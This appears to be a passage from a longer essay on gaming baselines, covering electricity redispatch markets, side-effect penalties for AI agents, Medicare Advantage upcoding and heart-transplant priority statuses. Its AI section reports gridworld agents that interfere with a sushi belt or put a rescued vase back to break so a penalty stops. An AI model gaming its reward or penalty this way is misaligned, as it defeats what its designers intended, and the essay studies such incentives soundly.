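In European electricity markets, a power station's own sales can become the baseline. Most trading happens the day before delivery. The market is divided into zones, usually one per country. Each zone has a single price for each delivery period, as if the power lines inside it could carry any amount. Sometimes the stations sell more power than a line can carry. The system operator then has to *redispatch*, which means getting stations on one side of the bottleneck to produce less and stations on the other side to produce more.

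Some countries hold a market for these changes. A station that has to produce less buys back the power it sold the day before, at a lower price, and keeps the difference. Because it earns this money for producing less than it had planned, it gains from planning to produce more. Traders call this the increase-decrease game, or *inc-dec game*. Hirth and Schlecht (2020) model it for a single zone in *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets*.

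Suppose all the customers in a zone live in the south and need 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) in one hour. The line from the north can carry 500 MWh. Stations in the north can produce 600 MWh at 20 euros per MWh, and older stations there can produce another 300 at 50 euros. Stations in the south can produce 700 at 40 euros. If every station offers its power at cost, the 600 MWh from the north sell first, followed by 400 from the south, and the price for everyone is 40 euros. The north has then sold 100 MWh more than the line can carry. The operator buys 100 MWh from the south at 40 euros and sells 100 back to northern stations at 20 euros, which is what they save by not producing.

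The owners of the older stations see that they can sell at 40 euros and buy back at 20. They offer their power at 20 euros, far below cost, and sell all 300 units.

| In one hour | Stations offer at cost | Older northern stations offer at 20 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Sold by the north | 600 MWh | 900 MWh |
| Sold by the south | 400 MWh | 100 MWh |
| Excess over the line's capacity | 100 MWh | 400 MWh |
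| Cost of redispatch | 2,000 euros | 8,000 euros |
| Produced in the north and south | 500 and 500 MWh | 500 and 500 MWh |

Actual production is the same in both cases. The older stations earn 6,000 euros for staying switched off, which the operator pays and passes on to its customers. Stations in the south can use a similar strategy when the redispatch price there is higher than the day-ahead price, by withholding power from the day-ahead market and selling it to the operator later.

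No station in the example has to be large enough to influence prices. Hirth and Schlecht prove that the game can work under perfect competition, contrary to claims that it requires market power. They also find that it gives investors a reason to build in the wrong places, because an old station in the north can earn money for being on the crowded side of the line.

The older stations risk a loss, because if the line turned out to have enough room, they would have to produce at a cost of 50 euros what they had sold for 40. Eicke, Hirth and colleagues (2025), in *Congestion Management Games in Electricity Markets*, find that the game is still rational when stations are uncertain about the network. They also tried seven variations of their model, and none removed the game entirely.

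Companies have gamed real electricity markets this way. After California liberalised electricity in the late 1990s, it set up a market with two zones, and companies including Enron exploited congestion within the zones. Hertie School's *Study*, a news item on Hirth and Schlecht's work, reports that regulators had judged the design flawed by 1999 and that the gaming contributed to the state's energy crisis of 2000–01.

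The lines between Scotland and England became a bottleneck after the two markets merged in 2005. *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it* (Holmberg, 2024) reports an estimate by the British regulator, Ofgem, that the inc-dec game there had added £19–36 million to redispatch costs. Companies can play the game without market power, but Ofgem put the cost of companies using their market power at the same bottleneck much higher, at £106–115 million.

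Some British wind farms used the cruder method of overstating how much they would produce. Holmberg cites a Bloomberg estimate that this cost consumers about £100 million a year. An overstated forecast is a falsified record, which the operator could check against the wind. Checking the capacity of the older stations in the example would reveal nothing wrong, because they could have produced what they sold.

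Germany pays stations for redispatch according to their estimated costs, so an older northern station that had sold a unit at 40 euros would have to hand over the 50 euros it saved by not producing, and would lose 10 euros. Hirth and other researchers estimated in 2019 that redispatch volumes in Germany would rise by 300 to 700 per cent if it switched to a market for redispatch. Holmberg reports this forecast without showing how it was calculated.

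Payment by cost requires knowing the costs, which is feasible for a gas-fired station but difficult for a factory that could postpone some of its work. Neon's *Congestion Management & System Operation*, a page from Hirth's consultancy, gives this difficulty as a reason to consider a market, but warns that a market "invites baseline manipulation". Another option is to pay customers for being available, whether or not the operator calls on them. *Analysis of a capacity-based redispatch mechanism* (2025) finds that this payment also gives them a reason to change their consumption.

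The more thorough remedy is to set separate day-ahead prices on each side of a bottleneck. In the example, northern power would sell for 20 euros from the start, so the older stations would have nothing to gain. California made this change in 2009, and every deregulated electricity market in the United States has now made it. European governments have found regional prices within a country politically difficult. CEER, the association of European energy regulators, expects in its *Paper on redispatching* (2024) that "rational agents will eventually exploit" the gap as long as these governments keep large zones with redispatch markets.

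### Putting the vase back on the belt

Designers of AI agents also use baselines, often to discourage change. An agent that earns points for carrying a box across a room may knock over a vase, because nobody included the vase in its reward. The designer cannot list every object in the room, but can subtract a general penalty for disturbing things. At each step the agent then receives

r − β · d(s; s′),

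where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are and β sets the strength of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three choices of baseline in small grid-based games.

The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began. It works as long as only the agent changes anything. In one game, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. With two of the three distance measures the researchers tested, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the customer would have changed the world permanently by eating it. The researchers call this *interference*.

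The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But in another game, a vase is moving towards the end of the belt, where it will break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so a safe vase counts as a disturbance.

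Suppose the penalty is 1 point for every step at which the vase is safe. The game lasts 20 steps, so an agent that rescues the vase at once and leaves it on the floor loses nearly 20 points. An agent that rescues the vase, collects the 50 points and puts the vase back on the belt loses only a few, because the vase then breaks, the world matches the baseline again and the penalty stops. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. The penalty was meant to protect the vase, but it gives the agent a reason to break it. Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.98, where 1 is the desired behaviour.

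The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it does so. From then on, doing nothing means leaving the vase on the floor, so putting it back counts as a new disturbance and does not cancel the earlier penalty.

Because this baseline moves with the agent, the agent can avoid the penalty for delayed damage. When it puts the vase on the belt, the vase is still whole, so the immediate change is small. By the time the vase breaks, skipping the latest action would not have saved it, so the baseline also includes a broken vase. To prevent this, the researchers calculate what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, and compare the two futures. The vase breaks only in the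 future that starts from the actual state, so the agent is penalized for the damage when it puts the vase on the belt.

The results also depended on how the researchers measured distance. *Unreachability* measures how hard it is to get from the current state back to the baseline. *Relative reachability* covers every state x that the agent might want to reach:

d(s; s′) = the average over all x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

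R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already at x, and with discounting it shrinks with each step the agent needs to get there. *Attainable utility* replaces these states with a set of other possible rewards and measures how much the agent's ability to earn them has changed. The researchers tested eight measures on the vase, counting variants with and without discounting and variants that penalise gains as well as losses.

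| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Relative reachability and attainable utility lead the agent to remove it | Safe under all eight measures |
| Inaction | Left alone | Put back under five measures, and some of the time under a sixth |
| Stepwise inaction | Left alone | Safe under all eight measures |

Under the inaction baseline, the two measures that reliably kept the vase safe did not use discounting and penalised only losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so they imposed no penalty for it and the agent had nothing to offset. For the same reason, they cannot discourage reversible disturbances. Unreachability failed a separate test with all three baselines because it gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability and attainable utility both passed all these tests when used with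 the stepwise baseline.

The first version of the paper already contained relative reachability. In 2019, Turner and colleagues extended it to attainable utility and used a stepwise baseline, but compared the two futures at only one later moment. The revised paper compares them at every later step, which also detects damage after that moment.

Krakovna and colleagues say there may be bad incentives they have not considered, and they do not claim to have solved the problem. Their program calculated how easily it could get from every state to every other, which is feasible only in tiny worlds, and it used a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if it did nothing. They tuned the strength of each penalty using a score for what the designers really wanted, which a designer outside the laboratory would not have.

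The stepwise baseline also removes a good reason to undo things. If an agent opens a door to carry in a box, it is penalised at that moment for opening the door. Closing the door again doesn't cancel that penalty, and may add another under the measures that penalise every change. A designer who wants the door closed has to reward that separately.

The researchers concede a further problem with using "doing nothing" as the default. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it. Following the road would be a better default, but it is hard to define one that suits every task, and any method that relies on a default policy has to choose one. A municipality that measured home care against no care would have the same problem, because a frail client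 left alone soon declines, and even poor care would earn a fee for improvement.

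## Risk scores raised on paper: diagnoses in health insurance

The home-care company in the first example earned 100 euros a month for each point of a client's need. The United States pays private health insurers in much the same way, through a programme called Medicare Advantage. Medicare is public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. Under traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Under Medicare Advantage, it pays an insurer a monthly sum for each member, and the insurer pays for the care. In July 2025 the private plans had 34.9 million members, 55 per cent of those who could join, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by MedPAC, an independent commission that advises Congress. MedPAC expects the plans to receive $615 billion in 2026.

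To discourage creaming, Medicare pays insurers more for members whose illnesses are expensive to treat, which is called *risk adjustment*. But the insurers report the diagnoses themselves, so they gain by reporting as many as they can, which is called *upcoding*.

Insurers have much less reason to make members ill than to record extra diagnoses. The extra payment for an illness roughly matches what traditional Medicare spends on treating it, and the insurer has to pay for that treatment if the member is really ill. An extra diagnosis that leads to no treatment brings in the same payment and costs the insurer almost nothing.

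### From a diagnosis to a monthly payment

When a member sees a doctor, the doctor enters diagnosis codes in the record of the visit. The insurer passes the codes to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. A code counts only if it comes from a hospital stay, an outpatient visit or a face-to-face meeting with a health professional (which can be by video), and if the member's medical record contains evidence for it.

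CMS then sorts the codes into categories of conditions that cost about the same to treat. Some categories are ranked by severity. Chronic kidney disease has four, for example, and a patient with codes in several of them counts only in the most severe. Each category adds a fixed amount to the patient's risk score, as do age, sex and a few other personal details. A score of 1.0 means CMS expects the person to cost as much as the average patient in traditional Medicare. Each month, CMS pays the insurer the plan's base rate multiplied by the score. Diagnoses from one year determine the next year's payments.

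MedPAC illustrates this with 2022 amounts for an 80-year-old man who is not poor enough for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

| Recorded about the patient | Payment per year | Payment per month |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex only | $6,726 | $561 |
| Diabetes without complications as well | $8,010 | $668 |
| Vascular disease as well | $11,630 | $969 |

The code for vascular disease is worth $3,620 a year. Among the 20 most common categories, the average is about $3,400.

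Extra codes also help an insurer win members. Each plan bids its own estimate of what ordinary Medicare care will cost. If the bid is below a limit that CMS sets for the county, the plan receives part of the difference, mostly to spend on extras such as glasses and hearing aids. The limit rises with the members' risk scores. In another of MedPAC's examples, two plans have the same members, who cost each plan $900 a month. One plan has an average score of 0.97 and gets $15 per member for extras. The other has recorded more diagnoses, so its score is 1.03 and it gets $52. The second plan looks more generous to people choosing between them, though it is no better at providing care.

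### How insurers find more diagnoses

Insurers can use what they already know about their members to look for missing diagnosis codes. If a woman collects insulin from the pharmacy and nobody has recorded diabetes, her insurer can guess that a code is missing. Some insurers send doctors a form listing the suspected conditions and pay them for completing it or for each code they confirm, while others buy the medical practice.

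Insurers can also conduct *chart reviews*, in which staff they hire search a patient's old medical records for conditions that the doctor did not put on the claim. MedPAC found that chart reviews in 2022 turned up at least one condition relevant to payment for 12 million members. For 5.8 million of them, at least one such condition appeared in no other report of a visit or hospital stay that year. These conditions brought the plans about $24 billion in 2023.

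Several lawsuits accuse insurers of using chart reviews only to add codes, never to remove wrong ones. Such a review has the same flaw as the fee that paid for falls in need and charged nothing for rises. Even if doctors forget to record conditions as often as they enter false ones, correcting only the omissions raises the score. Some insurers and their contractors also use artificial intelligence to find the charts most likely to yield money.

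A *health risk assessment* is a questionnaire and check-up meant to identify what care a person needs, and it may rely on what patients say about their own health. Insurers often send a nurse to the member's home to do one. MedPAC puts the money from diagnoses found only in assessments at $15 billion in 2023. About 80 per cent of such money comes from ordinary yearly check-ups, so home visits account for about $3 billion, though critics have paid most attention to them.

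Chart reviews and assessments together brought in $34 billion, or 8 per cent of all payments to the plans. This is less than the sum of the two separate figures, presumably because some diagnoses fall under both. The combined amount accounts for about half of the difference in coding between private plans and traditional Medicare in that year.

### False codes, old codes and untreated conditions

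The inspector general of the US health department has audited at least 30 contracts with insurers, checking diagnoses that were especially likely to be wrong. The medical records did not support 70 per cent of these diagnoses. For acute strokes reported by a doctor but not by a hospital, the error rate was 96 per cent. Most of these patients had presumably had a stroke at some time, since the inspector general concluded that the right code was generally "history of stroke", which adds nothing to the payment. These rates are a poor guide to diagnoses in general, because the auditors looked where they expected to find errors.

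A true diagnosis can also bring the insurer money for care that nobody provides. An assessment may find mild kidney disease in a man who gets no treatment for it that year, perhaps because he needs none or because his doctor never heard about it. The insurer still receives what traditional Medicare spends on an average patient with that code. MedPAC thinks such a diagnosis should not affect payment unless a later visit shows that somebody is managing the condition.

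Both complaints came up in a case against Kaiser Permanente, which runs its own insurance plans, hospitals and medical groups. The US Justice Department alleged that Kaiser had pressed doctors to add diagnoses to patients' records after a visit, sometimes many months later. The department said that some patients did not have the added condition, and that in other cases the visit had not dealt with it. In January 2026 Kaiser's affiliates agreed to pay $556 million to settle the claims. They admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement doesn't establish how many of the added diagnoses were false.

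Insurers could be overpaid even if every code were true and every condition treated. CMS sets the value of each diagnosis using data from traditional Medicare, where doctors leave many conditions unrecorded because their fees depend mostly on the services they provide and hardly at all on diagnoses. Suppose traditional Medicare covers ten men aged 80. Six are healthy and cost $6,000 a year each, and four have vascular disease and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $76,000. Their doctors record the disease in only two of the four.

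CMS then sees two men with vascular disease who cost $10,000 each, and eight who appear not to have it but cost $7,000 on average because two of them actually do. It sets the basic payment at $7,000 and the supplement for vascular disease at $3,000. An insurer that covers ten men exactly like these and records all four cases receives $82,000. If it provides the same care at the same cost, it has $6,000 left over, and an auditor would find nothing wrong. The payments would be correct only if the insurer missed as many diagnoses as the traditional doctors did.

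This insurer has raised its score by keeping fuller records than those CMS used to set the prices. It has not falsified a record or made anyone ill.

It is hard to say how much of the extra coding is of this harmless-looking kind, and MedPAC admits that it often cannot separate the causes with the available data. It cites one study in which private plans reported obesity 96 per cent more often than traditional Medicare, and moderate kidney disease 56 per cent more often. In another study, researchers used laboratory results and medical records and found that, after adjusting for age and sex, neither condition was more common among private members, though diabetes was. Together these studies suggest that private members are not much sicker than those in traditional Medicare. The extra codes may still be accurate, since doctors in traditional Medicare may not write down that a patient is obese.

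A third study followed doctors who joined company-owned practices. The risk scores of their private-plan patients rose by 25 per cent within two years and by 35 per cent within five. A real decline in health is hard to accept as the explanation, because the patients did not use more care and scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise.

### Separating coding from selection

A plan may also receive too much because of who joins it, which is called *favourable selection*. Two women can have the same diagnoses and risk score even if one sees a doctor every week and the other avoids doctors. CMS pays the average for both. If the woman who avoids doctors is more likely to choose a private plan, the plan receives more than she costs, with no change to her record or her health. The scope for this is large because medical spending is so uneven. About 70 per cent of people in Medicare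 cost less than the average for their risk, according to Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026).

Selection makes upcoding hard to measure. If the scores of private plan members differ from other people's, the cause may be their health or their insurers' coding. The economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton tried to separate the two, first in the draft *Upcoding or Selection?* (2014) and then in a widely cited working paper. They looked at the average score of everyone in a county, in private plans and traditional Medicare together.

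Suppose a county has 100 people with an average score of 1.0, and ten of the healthier ones, with scores of 0.8, move to a private plan. The move changes the averages within the plan and within traditional Medicare, but the county still has the same people, so its average would stay at 1.0 if everyone coded alike. If the plan's coding raises each mover's score by 10 per cent, to 0.88, the county average rises to 1.008. Private plans grew faster in some counties than in others, so the economists could compare that growth with the change in each county's average score. The rise in the average for each additional private member gives the coding difference, regardless of who chose to move. The method assumes that health was not also worsening in the counties where private plans were growing fastest.

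Geruso and Layton (2015) estimate in *Upcoding* that people in private plans have risk scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than they would have in traditional Medicare. The difference is greatest where insurers and doctors are most closely integrated, as in plans that physicians own. The economists attribute this to insurers' differing control over doctors, because the insurer wants the codes but the doctor has to enter them. The later study of company-owned practices fits this explanation.

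MedPAC measures the coding difference another way, by comparing the risk scores of private plan members with those of people in traditional Medicare who match them in age, sex, Medicaid status and whether they live in an institution. It assumes the two groups are equally healthy on average and attributes any remaining difference to coding. To measure selection, it looks at what people who switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan had cost before they switched. From this it estimates that in 2023 private plan members would have cost traditional Medicare only 91 per cent of what their scores predicted. Paying the predicted amount would therefore be paying about 10 per cent too much (100/91 ≈ 1.10).

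For 2026 MedPAC projects that the government will pay 14 per cent more for these members than traditional Medicare would have spent on them.

| Source of the difference in 2026 | Per cent | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable selection | 11 | 57 |
| Coding, after CMS's standard deduction | 4 | 22 |
| Everything else | −1 | −3 |
| Total | 14 | 76 |

Eliminating upcoding entirely would therefore leave most of the difference in place. Much of the $76 billion pays for the extras that attract members rather than going to the insurers as profit. The figure is also uncertain. A year earlier MedPAC had projected a difference of 20 per cent for 2025, and it has since lowered its estimates of coding because new data showed slower growth and a stronger effect from a revised risk model.

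The insurers also dispute the selection figure. A study by the data company Inovalon, with support from the insurers' trade body AHIP, concluded that private plans attract people who are costlier than their scores predict. It compared 10,287 new retirees in private plans with similar people in traditional Medicare. An article in Health Affairs Forefront argues that this small group does not represent 35 million members, many of whom joined later or are disabled. One of the article's two authors is a former vice chair of MedPAC, so he is not neutral. But MedPAC cites two studies, one of them by Inovalon, of people who joined a private plan as soon as they became eligible. Both found even more favourable selection than MedPAC does.

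### The lower estimate from Medicare's officials

Early in 2026, CMS officials published a paper that put the effect of coding at only 1.5 to 2 per cent. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) contrasts this with MedPAC's earlier figure of 10 per cent and concludes that MedPAC's method has "major flaws".

The CMS officials used the same method as MedPAC and also found that coding raised payments by 10 per cent in 2022, after the standard deduction. Their lower figure is an estimate of what would have happened that year if a risk model CMS has since introduced had already been fully in force. The new model gives less weight to the diagnoses private plans record most heavily. On the podcast Health Affairs This Week, the economist Benedic Ippolito called the result provocative, since the new model and some other policies would have removed nearly the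 whole problem. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that wants tighter payment rules, points out in a letter to CMS that MedPAC and CMS both put the new model's effect at about 8 percentage points, which would leave about 2 of the original 10.

MedPAC's estimate of 4 per cent is for 2026, when the new model is fully in force. It includes growth in coding since 2022, which the officials did not try to estimate. Between 2023 and 2024, the coding difference grew by 0.7 points under the old model. Four years at that rate would add 2.8 points, slightly more than the gap between the two estimates. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the two sides have little to disagree about except how insurers' coding has changed since 2022.

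The agreement between the two estimates for 2022 is weaker evidence than it may appear, because both assume that private members are as sick as other people of the same age, sex and income. If private members are sicker, both estimates are too high, and if they are healthier, both are too low. Studies with other methods offer a better check. One followed people who moved from traditional Medicare to private plans and put the coding difference at 18.6 per cent in 2021, before the deduction. MedPAC reports that this and other recent estimates are all slightly above its own.

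Neither figure establishes what will happen next. When CMS removed some diagnoses from an earlier model, coding grew faster for a time as insurers got used to the new list. MedPAC's projection for 2026 does not explicitly account for such a speedup.

### What the countermeasures leave open

The oldest countermeasure is a uniform deduction. Since 2010 the law has required CMS to reduce all private risk scores to offset the difference in coding. The reduction began at 3.41 per cent and has been 5.9 per cent, the legal minimum, since 2018. CMS may deduct more than the minimum but never has. According to AHIP's *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), CMS in effect rejected MedPAC's higher figures by staying at the minimum. But the CMS officials' own estimate for 2022 matched MedPAC's, so that reading is hard to defend.

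MedPAC calculates that a deduction of 9.3 per cent would cancel the average difference in 2026, but it would leave insurers with nearly the same incentive to look for diagnoses. For the 80-year-old man, a deduction of 5.9 per cent lowers the payment with both diagnoses from $11,630 to $10,944, and the payment with diabetes alone from $8,010 to $7,537. This reduces the value of the vascular code only from $3,620 to $3,407, so the insurer will keep looking for it unless finding it costs more than that.

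The deduction also falls on insurers that never coded heavily. In 2024 about half of the companies, with 16 per cent of the members, coded so little that the deduction cost them more than their coding had brought in. Eight companies had scores more than 20 per cent above the level of traditional Medicare and kept most of the gain. An insurer that codes no more than doctors in traditional Medicare do loses money under this rule, which gives it a reason to code more.

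Version 28, the revised risk model, changes insurers' incentives. UT Austin's *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of 2 Billion* (2015) quotes Geruso's advice to attach "less importance" to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate, and CMS took broadly this approach from 2024. It dropped some diagnoses, including angina, a type of chest pain that the heaviest-coding plans had reported 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. It also set a single value for three categories of diabetes. Compared with traditional Medicare, private plans had been reporting fewer cases of diabetes without complications and many more with them. An insurer now gains nothing by moving a patient between these categories, though it still gains by finding diabetes in the first place.

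CMS phased the model in over three years. MedPAC estimates that, fully applied in 2024, it would have cut the coding difference, before the deduction, from about 18 to about 9 per cent. The reduction was largest where coding was heaviest, averaging 23 points among companies more than 25 per cent above traditional Medicare and less than 2 points among those below it. But it varied considerably between similar companies. Three that had all been between 14.5 and 14.9 per cent above traditional Medicare ended up 0.5, 8.6 and 11.8 per cent above it.

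When CMS drops a diagnosis from risk adjustment, patients who really have the condition still need treatment. If the payments for their other diagnoses don't cover the cost, insurers will again prefer members without the condition. CMS therefore cannot keep dropping every condition that insurers exaggerate without partly defeating the purpose of risk adjustment.

In January 2026 CMS proposed to ignore, for 2027 payments, diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, which insurers submit without tying them to a particular visit, as Becker's *CMS proposes nearly flat Medicare Advantage payments for 2027* explains. The final rule keeps this exclusion but exempts members who switch insurers, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments*. CMS expects the exclusion to lower payments by 1.5 per cent on average. It will also ignore diagnoses from telephone-only conversations,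 which it expects will not change the average payment. Overall, payments will still rise by 2.48 per cent, or more than $13 billion, as American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* reports.

The ban covers only part of the problem MedPAC described. Diagnoses from reviews still count if the insurer can link them to a visit. Diagnoses from health risk assessments, including those done at home, also still count, although MedPAC has recommended since 2016 that CMS exclude them. Insurers can also respond by getting a doctor to record the condition at the next appointment. Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* calls this "recapture" and warns that it could reduce the savings and add to the cost of compliance. The patient may benefit if the appointment leads to treatment, but if the doctor only records the condition, the insurer gets the same code at a slightly higher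 cost. Brookings also calculated that the policies CMS proposed in January would narrow the coding difference by 2.4 points in 2027, which is less than the difference MedPAC projects for 2026.

CMS also audits samples of diagnoses against patients' medical records. These audits deter an insurer from reporting a stroke that never happened, provided it expects to be caught and to pay for it, but CMS has carried out few of them so far. Even if CMS audited every record, it would accept the kidney disease that nobody treats, as long as a doctor had documented it. It would also accept all four cases of vascular disease among the ten men, and the insurer would keep its $6,000. To recover that money, CMS would have to set its prices from records as complete as the insurer's. The law already provides for a risk model based on the private plans' own data, but MedPAC considers the data that plans submit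 about their members' care too incomplete to rely on.

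## Need brought about in fact: transplant lists and sports drafts

Medicare's private insurers have little reason to make a member ill, because they would have to pay for the treatment. But a hospital that wants a donor heart for its patient and a basketball club that wants the best young player in the country are both in queues that favour the worst off. Either can move up by bringing about the condition that the queue rewards, without reporting anything false.

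### Six statuses for people who need a heart

American surgeons gave 4,146 adults a new heart in 2024, and far more were waiting for one, according to the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* by Colvin, Smith and colleagues. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, gives priority to the patients who need a transplant most urgently.

Until October 2018, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sorted heart transplant candidates into three tiers, and the top tier included patients facing very different levels of danger. According to *Strategies for Expanding Donors Pool in Heart Transplantation*, a patient on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, could share a tier with a stable patient on a left ventricular assist device (LVAD). A durable LVAD is an implanted pump that people can live with at home for years.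 OPTN replaced the three tiers with six statuses, the first four of which differ mainly in the treatment a patient is getting.

| Status | Typical patient | Share of adult candidates, 2019 | Share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On ECMO | 4.2% | 9.3% |
| 2 | On a balloon pump or another temporary pump | 20.2% | 31.0% |
| 3 | On high doses of drugs that strengthen the heartbeat | 11.7% | 7.2% |
| 4 | Stable on a durable LVAD | 31.9% | 25.8% |

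Status 5 is for people who need a second organ as well, and status 6 is for the remaining active candidates.

A balloon pump is a catheter with a balloon at its end, which a doctor threads into the aorta. The balloon inflates and deflates to help the heart pump blood. Doctors use it for *cardiogenic shock*, in which the heart pumps too little blood to keep the other organs working. The usual alternative is *inotropes*, drugs that make the heart muscle contract more strongly. OPTN treated use of the pump as a sign of danger, reasonably assuming that doctors turn to it when a patient is very ill.

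But the doctor also decides whether to insert the pump. If she moves a patient from high-dose inotropes to a balloon pump, he can go from status 3 to status 2, and the difference is large. Bradbrook, Lindblad and colleagues, in *Changes to Adult Heart Allocation Improve Candidate Stratification*, report 1,891 transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting in status 2 and 305 in status 3. (One patient-year is one person waiting for a year. The rates exceed 100 because most of these people wait for weeks.)

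Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, call this the "device game". A pump inserted to gain priority is an induced state. Unlike the home-care client, who lost strength, the patient has a heart no weaker than before, but he takes on new risks, including bleeding and poor blood supply to the abdominal organs. Moving him up the list also makes somebody else wait longer for a heart.

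### What transplant centres did with the new rules

Simulations run before the change assumed that hospitals would keep treating patients as before. Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers After the New Adult Heart Allocation*, checked what hospitals actually did. They compared 1,567 adults who joined the list between December 2018 and April 2019 with 1,606 who joined in the same months a year earlier. To estimate what to expect if treatment hadn't changed, they assigned each earlier patient one of the new statuses based on treatments, diagnoses and heart measurements.

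The share of new patients in status 2 was 14 percentage points higher than expected, while the shares in statuses 3, 4 and 6 were lower by 5, 4 and 8 points. Use of balloon pumps rose by 4 points and ECMO by 1.2, while use of low-dose inotropes fell by 18. The share of patients with an *exception*, a request to place a patient in a status whose standard criteria the patient doesn't meet, rose by 12 points. A regional board of reviewers rules on these requests. Exceptions rose three times as much as balloon pump use, so a good part of the early shift may have come from written requests rather than changes in treatment.

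A longer comparison found the same pattern at nearly every centre. Ran, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy*, compared about 4,500 candidates from the 15 months after December 2018 with a similar number from the same months two years earlier. The 96 centres put 25.5 per cent of the later group in the top two statuses, while the researchers expected 7.0 per cent. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, 91 of the 96 centres put a higher share in those statuses than expected. The excess ranged from 4.8 to 50.4 percentage points, and half of the centres fell between 14.0 and 23.3.

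Differences between patients are unlikely to explain such a wide spread, since the comparison already adjusts for them. The spread suggests that centres made different choices about similar patients. Centres in areas where top-tier patients had received hearts at the highest rate under the old rules had almost ten times the odds of using the new top statuses. Doctors there may already have been in the habit of treating patients with the list in mind, or they may have faced more competition for hearts. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

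OPTN had reason to expect this. In *Trends in the Number and Medical Urgency of Adult Heart Transplant Candidates*, Parker, Churpek and colleagues (2017) found that after OPTN widened the sharing of hearts in 2006, centres became more likely to use low-dose inotropes and durable LVADs to put less urgent patients in the top tier. After adjusting for other differences, they also found that top-tier patients after 2008 were no more likely than other patients to die or become too ill for a transplant.

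Carmack (2023), in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, a briefing for OPTN's board, recalls that commenters in 2016 also warned specifically about the balloon pump. They expected centres to use it to raise their patients' status, because it is easier to insert than devices that would qualify a patient for a lower status. The heart committee tightened the criteria but left the pump in status 2, because it had reviewed death rates and found that patients on balloon pumps were then dying about as often as others it planned to put in that status.

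That evidence was sound, but it dated from before balloon pumps gave patients this priority. Once they did, the share of recipients with a pump at the time of transplant rose from 13 per cent to nearly 40. By 2022, as Goodhart's law would predict, the death rate of patients with pumps on the waiting list was closer to that of status 3.

### Gaming or better treatment

Clinicians may have had good medical reasons for using more balloon pumps. A balloon pump helps a failing heart, and a patient who will probably get a transplant within days needs only a short-term device. Under the old rules, the same patient might have waited for months, so a durable LVAD made more sense. A doctor could therefore change the treatment in response to the rule and still choose what is best for the patient.

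*Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival amongst non-extracorporeal membrane oxygenation high-urgency heart* compares high-priority patients from before and after the change, leaving out those on ECMO. The share with balloon pumps rose from 12 to 42 per cent, while time on the list fell from 71 to 19 days and deaths on the list fell from 19 to 7 per cent. Survival three years after transplant stayed about the same, at 86 and 85 per cent.

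These figures would also improve if centres moved healthier people into the urgent group. Suppose a tier holds 100 patients, of whom 20 die waiting. If centres add 100 healthier patients, of whom 5 die, the tier's death rate falls from 20 to 12.5 per cent, although nobody is any safer. The later patients were not clearly healthier, since slightly more of them had high blood pressure in the lungs, but a few listed conditions are not enough to tell how close they were to death.

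Patients on ECMO give better evidence, because there is less doubt that they are gravely ill. Quader, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing Heart*, cite a study in which these patients' wait on the machine fell from seven days to four after the change, and their deaths on the list fell from 19.3 to 6.3 per cent. Centres also used ECMO more often after the change, so the patients on it before and after may differ somewhat.

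Patients moving between tiers does not affect the death rate across the whole adult list. That rate fell from 14.9 per 100 patient-years in 2013 to 8.7 in 2019, and was 8.4 in 2024, according to Colvin and colleagues. The new rules were in force for little more than a year between 2013 and 2019. They probably helped the sickest patients, but they are unlikely to explain the whole fall, especially as the number of adult transplants nearly doubled between 2013 and 2024.

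Doctors interpret the evidence differently. In the University of Michigan's *Does the new heart transplant allocation policy encourage gaming by providers?*, Jessica Golbus, a transplant cardiologist, says that use of some temporary pumps rose as much as fivefold and that this "may reflect gaming of the system". Her co-author Monica Colvin describes such changes as an effort to find the best strategy for each patient. When OPTN proposed stricter rules for the balloon pump, some doctors replied that patients with the pump died less often because it worked.

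That reply is hard to answer with death rates alone, because the death rate on the pump would be low if the pump saves very sick people, but also if doctors give it to people who were never very sick. Other evidence could distinguish these explanations.

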